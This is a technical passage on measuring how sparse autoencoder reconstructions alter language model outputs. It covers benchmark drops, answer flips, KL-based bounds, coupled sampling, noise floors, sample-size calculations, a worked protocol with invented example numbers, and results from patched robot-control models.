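*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports benchmark scores for three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and those for TruthfulQA are from its single-answer multiple-choice version.

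| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, patched | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, patched | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 30.5 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 30.2 |

The standard errors are at most 0.5 points for MMLU and HellaSwag but about 1.6 for TruthfulQA, so the TruthfulQA differences are less certain.

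The 9B model lost twice as much accuracy on MMLU as on HellaSwag, while the 27B model lost over three times as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, a difference that no single loss figure would show. The 2B model lost about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU (5.1 of 24.3 points), and the 27B model lost about a fortieth. The table doesn't show that larger models keep their exam knowledge better, because the cause could be the particular SAEs rather than model size.

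Comparable scores are hard to find for newer models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They evaluated fidelity by the change in loss and the fraction of variance explained on educational web text like the training data, but not by accuracy on tasks. In the 1.7B model, the SAEs explained a substantial fraction of the variance at nearly every layer, but reconstructions at layers 2 to 4 made the patched model's predictions markedly worse. It would also be useful to test the patched models on questions in chat format, since SAEs trained on web text can fail on conversations.

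*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but its account of their training gives no benchmark scores with the reconstructions in place. It does compare which latents are active on the questions of two benchmarks to judge whether they test the same abilities. That comparison would be more convincing if the models could still answer the questions from the reconstructions.

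### Fitting the model to the SAE

Instead of improving the SAE, Chen and colleagues adjust the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction to its output:

$$Wx \;\longrightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

The matrix $B$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $A$ expands them to the size of the output. When $r$ is small, the two matrices have far fewer entries than $W$. Training keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to reduce the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

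After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters removed 30–55% of the cross-entropy increase that the Gemma Scope SAEs caused. On MMLU and HellaSwag, they restored between a quarter and a half of the lost accuracy. The patched 2B model's MMLU accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.8%, still 3.5 points below the original model's.

The gains were uneven, and the loss got worse at 37% of tokens. TruthfulQA also has three scores that measure the word overlap between answers the model writes itself and reference answers. For the 27B model, all three fell after adaptation, with BLEU dropping from 40.9 to 38.9. The standard errors were about 1.7 points, so this could be noise, but better next-token predictions did not clearly improve the written answers.

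Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research normally studies a frozen model and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that for someone who is going to use the SAE anyway, adapting the model brings the model and SAE together closer to the original model. They also checked whether the adapted model reached similar predictions through different internal computations. On 500,000 tokens, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the gain from adapting all the later layers, so the correction may be fairly simple.

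This is reassuring but doesn't make the two models interchangeable. Their predictions can match even if their computations differ, as with SAEs trained only on the output, because adapters could adjust the later layers to work with whatever information the SAE keeps.

How well an explanation of the adapted model applies to the original depends on which layers have adapters. In the Gemma Scope experiments, only the layers after the SAE have them. On any given text, the SAE then receives the same activations as in the original model, so the list of active latents still describes the original, but claims about what those latents cause describe the adapted model. In the TopK SAE experiments, all layers have adapters, so the active latents may change too.

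This concern grows as adapters repair more of the damage. When Chen and colleagues put seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, the loss was 7.83 nats without adapters and 2.78 with them. The model barely worked until the adapters were added, so they must account for much of what it can do.

A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the adapted model with the SAE in place. The explanation would then apply to the model that people use, but that model would be less accurate.

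### Sufficient and necessary reconstructions

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests one ability of GPT-2 small, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Ana and Tom went to the market, Tom gave a coin to", the model should continue with "Ana". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that do this, and Makelov and colleagues patch whole groups of them at once because patching a single head has less effect.

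The measure is the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averages about 3.3 for the original model, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely as the repeated one. The measure is more sensitive than accuracy because it can fall from 3.3 to 0.5 while the model still prefers the correct name.

Write $D(v)$ for the average of this difference when $v$ replaces the activation $x$, and $\bar{x}$ for the average activation on such sentences. The two scores are

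$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{D(\hat{x})}{D(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D(\bar{x} + \epsilon) - D(\bar{x})|}{|D(x) - D(\bar{x})|}$$

Sufficiency measures how well the model does the task with only the reconstruction. To test necessity, the experimenter replaces the reconstruction with the average activation and keeps the error $\epsilon$. If the model can still do the task, the error must contain information about the names.

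Suppose $D$ is 3.3 for the original activation, 2.64 for the reconstruction, 0.3 for the average activation and 1.8 for the average plus the error. Sufficiency is 0.8, which looks fairly good, but necessity is only $1 - 1.5/3.0 = 0.5$. The error alone supports half of the ability, so an explanation based on the latents would leave out a second copy of the information.

Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind did well on both tests, while SAEs trained on general web text did not. They suspect that the narrow training data suited the task better. As a reference, they built a dictionary by hand that describes each activation as the average activation plus three vectors, for the indirect object, the repeated name and the order of the names. This dictionary passed both tests, so a few vectors per activation can be enough for the model to do the task. The general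 SAEs were harder to build well because one dictionary had to cover all kinds of text.

This comparison used older L1-type SAEs and sentences that all follow a few templates, so newer SAEs or text that doesn't follow templates could give different results. The scores also depend only on the probabilities of the two names. If both names lost 99% of their probability to "the", the difference would stay at 3.3 and sufficiency would be 1, although the model would rarely produce either name. Reporting the KL divergence on the same sentences would reveal this change.

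### Answer flips

Two models can have the same accuracy and give different answers. Suppose the original and patched models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions:

| Original model | Patched model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 540 |
| right | wrong | 60 |
| wrong | right | 55 |
| wrong | wrong, same option | 320 |
| wrong | wrong, different option | 25 |

Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.5%, a difference that few papers would discuss, but 140 answers have changed. Accuracy shows only the new correct answers minus the lost ones, while the flip rate counts all changes. (Some papers count only changes between right and wrong, which would give 115 here.)

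The term comes from research on compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while the share of flipped answers could be 5% or more. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, and in half of those at least 7.2% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right. Equal counts are more likely to occur by chance in such a small set.

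If the patched model in the example randomly changed 14% of its answers to one of the other three options, accuracy would fall by 6.5 points, because 84 right answers would become wrong and only about 19 wrong ones would become right. When accuracy stays level, the changes probably occur mostly on questions where the model scored the right option and one other almost equally, so that a small disturbance can switch the answer in either direction.

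Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can change a model's outputs while barely changing its benchmark score. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaced one selected activation with its Gemma Scope reconstruction on each of 500 test examples. The task's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.014. Agreement with the original output, averaged over ten layers, ranged from 0.873 to 0.975 depending on the condition, so about one output in eight differed in the condition with the lowest agreement.

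Flips matter more for SAEs than for compression. Someone who compresses a model may accept different answers if they are equally good, but if an SAE changes an answer, its latents alone don't account for the original model's choice. Gemma 2 27B had a net loss of 1.2 points on MMLU, which could result from a flip rate of 2% or 20%.

Some answers flip even without a patch, because rounding can differ between runs and decide a near tie. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another compression study, measures this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and the questions in a different order. An SAE evaluation can do the same with the original model and compare the resulting flip rate with the patched model's.

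Flips may also indicate that a model's generated text has become worse. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed models with many flips were significantly worse in multi-turn conversations, as judged by both GPT-4 and the researchers, even when their benchmark accuracy had barely changed. But compression alters weights throughout a model, so the relation may be weaker for an SAE at a single layer.

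## Ways to compare the text two models write

If two models choose the same most likely token 98% of the time (98% top-1 agreement) and their disagreements are independent, their greedy outputs of 100 tokens match exactly only about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$). Many of the differences may be harmless rewordings, so an experimenter needs measures that distinguish a change in wording from a different answer.

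SAE researchers have no standard set of measures for comparing the text two models write. Most of the measures in this section come from work on compressing language models, comparing chatbots, and checking that a company is running the model it advertises. Applying them to patched models is a proposal rather than established practice.

### Where disagreements occur

Independence is only an approximation, because disagreements cluster where the original model is undecided. Let $z_v$ be the original model's score for token $v$, and $\delta_v$ the amount by which some disturbance changes it. The top token changes exactly when another token $v$ satisfies

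$$\delta_v - \delta_{\text{top}} > z_{\text{top}} - z_v$$

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state this condition and study it with rounding errors, by running the same model in two 16-bit number formats. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to maths questions changed. The median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where those answers first diverged, compared with about 5.9 at comparable steps in the answers that stayed the same.

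An SAE's error is much larger than a rounding error and can change token choices that are less close, but the same condition applies. *R2R* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing a small and a large language model. The small model's predictions had, on average, 3.8 times as much entropy (a measure of uncertainty) at tokens where the two models diverged as at other tokens.

Some outputs also contain many more undecided positions than others. Suppose the models disagree at 0.2% of positions in half the outputs and at 3.8% in the other half. The average is still 2%, but about 42% of the 100-token outputs now match exactly, because most of those in the first half do. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares programs for running the same model, found that outputs diverged much earlier on difficult benchmarks. An exact-match rate from one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide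 to the rate on another set.

### From next-token KL to whole outputs

KL divergence has a direct link to generated text. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model, given some prompt, writes the whole output $y$, and let $Q(y)$ be the same for the patched model. Both are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

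Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Averaging the left side over outputs that the original model writes gives the KL divergence between whole outputs. On the right, averaging over the next token while holding the earlier ones fixed gives the KL divergence at that position. The result is the chain rule:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

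An experimenter can therefore sample outputs from the original model, run them through the patched model and add up the token-level KLs. The patched model doesn't have to generate anything. KL measured on web pages can't be interpreted this way, because the original model didn't write them. KL measured on greedy outputs can't either, because they are not samples from $P$.

Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a limit on how differently the two models can behave:

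$$\text{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs, such as all refusals or all outputs in French. At 0.0001 nats per token, a 200-token output has a KL of 0.02, so TV is at most 0.1 and no behaviour's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL is 2 and the bound is 1, which gives no information because TV can't exceed 1.

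Published SAEs are far outside the range where the bound is useful. Even the lowest KL in *SharedSAE*, 0.186 nats per token on fixed text, would add up to 37 nats over 200 tokens. The KL would have to fall almost 2,000-fold to bring the bound down to 0.1.

Even a bound of 0.1 allows rare behaviours to become much more common. With a total KL of 0.02, something the original model does once in 10,000 outputs could happen once in 50. But a large KL doesn't prove that anything important changed. If the patched model began every answer with "Certainly" where the original always began with "Sure", TV would be 1 even if the rest of each answer were identical.

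The bound is tighter for tests that read only a short stretch of text. Cao and Vempala (2025, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*) consider a test that reads a prefix from the first model and the next $k$ tokens, then tries to detect whether the second model wrote those tokens. If $d$ is the average KL per token, the test's advantage, averaged over positions, is at most $\sqrt{kd/2}$, however long the document is. With $d = 0.01$ and $k = 10$, the bound is 0.22. It doesn't cover a patched model continuing text it wrote itself, because the prefix always comes from the first model.

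Pinsker's inequality is also loose, which an experimenter can avoid at the level of single tokens by measuring the overlap directly. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, do this for quantised (compressed) models. Their expected acceptance rate is

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\min\big(p_t(v),\,q_t(v)\big)$$

In practice, the sum covers the original model's ten most likely tokens. The EAR is the highest rate at which the two models could pick the same token, across all ways of linking their random choices. For one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the KL was 0.0172 and the EAR was 0.952. From that KL alone, Pinsker's inequality guarantees an EAR of only about 0.91.

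Helcig and colleagues call a compressed model lossless in distribution if its EAR is at least 0.99. This standard is less strict for long answers, because each additional token is another chance for the outputs to differ. If the linked models picked the same token 99% of the time, independently at each step, only about 13% of their 200-token outputs would be identical.

### The first differing token and the share that differ

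*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for compressed models. For both, the experimenter runs the original model's greedy output through the compressed model in a single pass. One measure, the first divergent token, is the first position at which the compressed model would have chosen a different token. Both models would have written the same text up to that point, so the measure finds where their greedy outputs separate without generating the compressed model's output.

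The measure needs a fixed set-up. Deiseroth and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, with 100-token completions. They compared models by the 75th percentile of the results, the statistic that varied most in their early experiments.

Their second measure is the number of divergent tokens, or their share of the output. It counts how often someone would have to correct the altered model to keep it on the original's text. The altered model's loss on that text sets an upper limit on this number. Wherever the altered model's most likely token differs from the original's, it gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, which adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to its total loss. If its average loss on a 100-token greedy output is 0.05 nats, the total is 5 nats, so at most 7 tokens can differ.

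Cross-entropy on existing text provides no such limit. Suppose that at every position of a text, the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the altered model gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. If the third token is always the one that appears in the text, both models have the same cross-entropy, but they disagree about the most likely token at every position. Deiseroth and colleagues prove a general version of this.

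Both measures ignore meaning, so they count replacing "big" with "large" the same as replacing "safe" with "unsafe". Helcig and colleagues ran 15 responses from Qwen3-8B, totaling 6,531 tokens, through a version of the model compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. The two models agreed on 98.1% of tokens, and the researchers found only small stylistic changes among the rest. That is about eight disagreements per response, so nearly every response would have changed if the compressed model had written it. A first-divergence score would have looked poor even though the researchers found no factual errors.

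If one of two free-running texts contains an extra word, every later word shifts by one place, so the rest of the text appears different when compared word by word. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, but it doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a contradiction.

### Sampling both models with the same random numbers

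Greedy outputs show only one path for each prompt, while most people use models with random sampling. Sampling the two models separately creates a new problem, because two outputs from the original model would usually differ as well. A remedy is to give both models the same random numbers. At each step, the sampler draws a random value $g_v$ for every token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks

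$$y_t = \arg\max_v\,\big(z_v/T + g_v\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. If two models have similar scores and receive the same $g_v$, they usually pick the same token.

In the earlier near-tie example, one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their greedy choices always differ. Separate samples from the two models agree about half the time, as would two samples from the original model. With shared random numbers, the models agree 98% of the time, which reflects how close their predictions are.

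*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares models on benchmarks using shared random draws. Sharing draws leaves each model's average accuracy unchanged but makes the difference between models easier to measure. Suppose each model's score on a prompt has variance $s^2$ across random draws. The difference between the two scores then has variance $2s^2$ with separate draws and $2s^2(1-\rho)$ with shared draws, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. On several benchmarks, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 in this formula. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the largest reductions for closely related models, such as quantised copies, and the same should apply to a patched model.

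Sharing random numbers helps less once the two texts diverge, because both models then receive the same numbers in different contexts. When a judge compares outputs in pairs, sharing also makes more of the pairs identical, which turns some wins and losses into ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that win rates, and in theory even rankings of three or more models, depend on whether the models share random numbers. Experimenters should report ties separately and say whether the models shared random numbers.

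*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to check companies that run models for customers. The checker feeds the company's output through a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers. The score at each position is the margin by which the copy's preferred token beats the company's, after adding the random values. Near ties produce small margins, so the score is more informative than a count of mismatches. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly.

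An experimenter could compute the same margins for a patched model. The test is so sensitive that it would probably detect any current SAE, so a positive result would show only that the outputs differ, which the KL already shows. The size of the margins and the kinds of tokens where they are large would be more useful.

### Comparing collections of outputs

Some measures compare the two collections of text as a whole, without pairing individual outputs. The best known is MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. It uses a language model to convert each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and compares how each collection is distributed across the clusters. The score approaches 1 as the two distributions become more alike.

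MAUVE can detect a general change in style or topic that isn't obvious from any single pair of outputs. It misses anything the vectors don't capture, such as a wrong date in an otherwise ordinary biography. It also doesn't take into account which prompt produced each text, so a patched model that gave the original model's answers to the wrong questions would still get a perfect score. Scores depend on the number of texts and clusters, so they are comparable only between runs with the same settings.

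Karvonen and colleagues describe an alternative from work on auditing called Model Equality Testing, which keeps track of the prompts. It rests on a similarity function $k$, for example the number of positions at which two outputs have the same character. The test compares similarity within each model's outputs with similarity between the two models:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(\tilde{y}, \tilde{y}') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y, \tilde{y})$$

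Here $y$ and $y'$ are separate outputs from the original model, and $\tilde{y}$ and $\tilde{y}'$ are separate outputs from the patched one. If both models have the same distribution of outputs, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The character-based version can detect a difference without access to the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

A common measure of diversity divides the number of different two-word sequences in a set of outputs by the total number of two-word sequences. The score falls when a model repeats itself or gives nearly the same answer every time. This is a risk with SAEs because reconstructions can sharpen a model's predictions, as *ScopeSAE* found. A high score isn't necessarily good, since random words also score high, so quality needs to be measured too.

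### Meaning, quality and behaviour

Semantic similarity compares two outputs to the same prompt by converting each into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. Most paraphrases correctly score high, but so can "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy", because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The score also needs a baseline, such as the average similarity between two outputs sampled from the original model. If that baseline is 0.85, a similarity of 0.83 between the original and patched models' outputs is a small change.

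In blind judging, people or another language model assess outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used it to measure the side effects of steering. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and had Llama-3.1-8B score each output for coherence, meaning correct grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They checked these scores against human raters and a grammar program, and also measured the outputs' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss that another model assigns to them.

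For SAEs, their method decodes the edited latents without adding the reconstruction error back, so a loss of coherence reflects both the edit and the error. Running the same test with no edit would measure the effect of the error alone.

Each of these scores has a weakness. Repetitive text scores well on perplexity because a sentence that appears for the fifth time is very easy to predict. Model judges can be influenced by an answer's length or by which answer they see first, so each pair should go to the judge in both orders. A judge of quality can also overlook a change of content. If the patched model recommends a different but equally sensible book, a fair judge will rate the two outputs equally. It therefore helps to ask separately which output is better and whether the two make the same claims.

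Comparing how often each model shows specific behaviours gives the results that are easiest to interpret. The experimenter lists the behaviours in advance, such as refusing a request, switching language, producing code that passes its tests or failing to finish an answer. The comparison misses differences in any behaviour that isn't on the list.

Such outcomes can be far more stable than the wording. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in the two number formats, the complete texts matched for 26% of problems, but both programs passed or both failed for 98%. The length of the text can also change when accuracy does not. Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B without reducing its benchmark accuracy, but on maths problems the compressed model wrote 2.2% more tokens of reasoning before it answered. A milder compression had no detectable effect on length.

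### The noise floor

All these comparisons need a noise floor, which is the result of comparing the original model with itself. If the outputs are randomly sampled, the experimenter generates a second set from the original model with a new random seed and pairs each output with the first one for the same prompt. If a judge rates 12% of those pairs as making different claims, a rate of 15% for the patched model mostly reflects sampling.

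Greedy generation also has a noise floor, caused by the same rounding that can flip benchmark answers. Because of rounding, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation on shared servers to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

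Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of 1,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B, all from the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same. After that, Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 completions and "New York City" in 8. All 1,000 completions were identical when the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this approach in SGLang, a program for running language models.

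The choice of hardware can matter more than this example suggests. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, the most common 16-bit format, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points for accuracy on competition maths problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2 points. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend either 32-bit arithmetic for greedy runs or several sampled runs with error bars.

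Adding an SAE can change the rounding, for example if the SAE computes in 32 bits and the model in 16. A good control is to run the SAE, add the reconstruction error back to its output and continue the forward pass. In exact arithmetic, this reproduces the original activation, so any change in the generated text comes from rounding or software, including bugs such as a patch at the wrong position.

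The effects of SAE errors should normally be well above this floor. In TinyLlama, switching number formats changed each score by about 0.026. By the small-error formula, a KL of 0.2 corresponds to score changes with a standard deviation of about 0.6. But even tiny errors have many chances to flip a token in a long greedy output, so the share of changed outputs can be high for both number-format changes and SAE errors. The experimenter should then compare how early the outputs diverge and how they differ.

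### Baselines for the size of the effect

The noise floor is the smallest difference worth discussing, and other baselines help to judge larger ones. Replacing the activation with its average sets a lower limit on performance, and any useful reconstruction should do much better. Perturbing the activation by the same distance as the reconstruction error shows how much of the damage any realistic error of that size would do. Comparing the patched model with a smaller one from the same family puts the loss on a more familiar scale. For example, the patched 8-billion-parameter model might solve as many problems as the unpatched 4-billion-parameter one, although the two may fail on different problems.

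Quantised copies are another useful reference because engineers know roughly how they behave. The 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier had a KL of 0.0172 and kept about 98% of the original's benchmark accuracy, which Helcig and colleagues consider too low to count as lossless. The SAEs in *SharedSAE* had KLs more than ten times as high. This is only a rough comparison because the models and texts differed, but it suggests that patching one layer with a typical SAE changes predictions much more than ordinary 4-bit compression of the whole model does.

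### How many outputs a comparison needs

Small differences in behaviour take many outputs to detect. Suppose the original model refuses 5% of certain requests and the patched model refuses 8%. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of outputs per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.1211}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}060$$

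These outputs have to be independent. Ten samples for each of 106 prompts would not be enough, because a model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again. If the correlation between samples from one prompt is 0.5, the 1,060 outputs provide only as much information as $1{,}060 / (1 + 9 \times 0.5)$, or about 190, independent ones. Adding new prompts therefore helps more than drawing extra samples from the same prompts.

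Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which they behave differently affect the comparison. Suppose the patched model alone refuses 4% of the prompts and the original alone refuses 1%. The difference is still 3 points, but now

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.05 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 430$$

prompts are enough. The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's, which asks whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. For behaviours too rare to compare this way, a simple limit is useful. If none of 300 independent outputs shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be about 1%.

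A small study may miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the models behave alike. To claim that a reconstruction is faithful, researchers should set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. Du and colleagues did this for a correction they applied to Qwen2.5-3B, using a margin of 5 percentage points and 600 maths problems. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 2.9, so they could rule out a fall of 5 points. They note that the same test is meaningless for TinyLlama, which couldn't lose 5 points because it solved only 2.3% of the problems to begin with.

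### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher has residual-stream SAEs for layers 9, 18 and 27 of a chat model with 36 layers, and wants to know how their reconstructions change its answers. A reasonable experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 different prompts in the model's chat format: 500 requests that it sometimes refuses, 300 maths and programming problems with automatic checks, and 200 open-ended questions. Name the main measure for each group before generating anything.
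2. Patch one layer at a time, at every position of the prompt and the answer except the first. Use the same number format and hardware throughout, with routines that don't depend on batch size.
3. Have the original model write a greedy answer of up to 500 tokens to each prompt. Feed these answers through each altered model and record the first differing token and the share that differ.
4. Sample an answer to each prompt from the original at temperature 1, and a second one with new random numbers. Sample one from a smaller model of the same family.
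5. For each layer, sample answers under four conditions: the reconstruction, the reconstruction with its error added back, a perturbation of matched size, and the average activation. Reuse the random numbers from the original's first answer, fixed separately for each prompt and position so that a longer answer to one prompt doesn't affect the next.
6. Feed the original's first set of sampled answers through the patched models to measure KL and EAR per token.
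7. Score the answers without revealing their source. A judge model compares open-ended answers with the original's in both orders, and people check a random 100 of its verdicts and a sample of the refusals.

Steps 4 and 5 produce 15 sets of 1,000 answers, or at most 7.5 million tokens. With these invented results for layer 18, the original model refuses 5.0% of the requests and solves 70% of the problems:

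| Measure | Error added back | Original, second sample | Reconstruction | Matched perturbation | Average activation | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median first differing token | 350 | – | 17 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| Differing tokens on the original's greedy text | 0.2% | – | 4.0% | 3.5% | 90% | 6.0% |
| Requests refused | 5.0% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Problems solved | 70% | 70% | 61% | 63% | 0% | 58% |
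| Judge prefers the original's first answer (ties count half) | 50% | 51% | 64% | 62% | 100% | 70% |

The patched model's solve rate is 9 points lower, while the matched perturbation lowers it by 7 points. Any realistic error of this size would therefore cause most of the loss, and a more accurate SAE should reduce it. Refusals rise by 3 points with the reconstruction but hardly at all with the matched perturbation, which suggests that the SAE loses or distorts something the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

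If the patched model alone refused 20 of the 500 requests and the original alone refused 5, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in refusal rate is roughly 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The researcher should also test the reconstruction against the matched perturbation directly, since a significant result for one and not the other doesn't establish a difference between them. The researcher could then read the 20 newly refused requests and repeat the experiment with new random numbers to see which refusals recur.

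A report of the experiment should give the results for all three layers, including any that show no change, with confidence intervals that treat each prompt as one unit. It should also give the SAE's L0 and fraction of variance explained, the positions patched, the sampling settings, the number format and the instructions to the judge. Publishing the outputs takes little effort and lets other researchers look for behaviours that weren't on the original list.

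## Experiments in which the patched model runs on its own output

Few published experiments let a patched model run on its own output, and the clearest of them involve robot control and molecule generation rather than prose. Researchers can score these results without a judge, because a robot either completes its task or fails, and a program can check whether a string of symbols describes a possible molecule.

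### Robot control

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* patches two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. OpenVLA outputs its movements as discrete tokens. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that outputs a series of upcoming movements as continuous numbers.

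The researchers trained SAEs with about 64 active latents per token on activations from the models' own runs. They then patched one layer at a time and had the patched model control a simulated robot arm on LIBERO, a benchmark of tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. For each patched layer, the model attempted each of 40 tasks 10 times.

| Model | Layer | Fraction of variance explained | Success, original | Success, patched |
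|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 0.982 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 0.987 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
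| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 0.984 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA failed all 400 attempts when patched with the SAE for its layer 16, even though that SAE has the highest fraction of variance explained in the table. Patching in the SAE for layer 17 of the action expert did no measurable harm, although its fraction of variance explained is one of the lowest.

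Only about 1,000 of the 32,768 latents (3.1%) at OpenVLA's layer 16 were ever active. A few directions may therefore hold almost all the variance there, as in the earlier example of an SAE that scores 0.999 but loses most directions. This is a guess, but measuring the participation ratio of the activations would test it.

### Compounding errors and stalled runs

The researchers attribute OpenVLA's failures to its discrete tokens, because one changed token sends the arm to a slightly different position and the errors then compound. Failed runs typically ended in a stall, in which the model output movements close to zero, the camera returned almost the same image, and the model output the same movements again. Layer 31 is the last layer, so little computation remains to amplify an error. In π0.5, a small change in an activation should usually cause only a small change in the movement.

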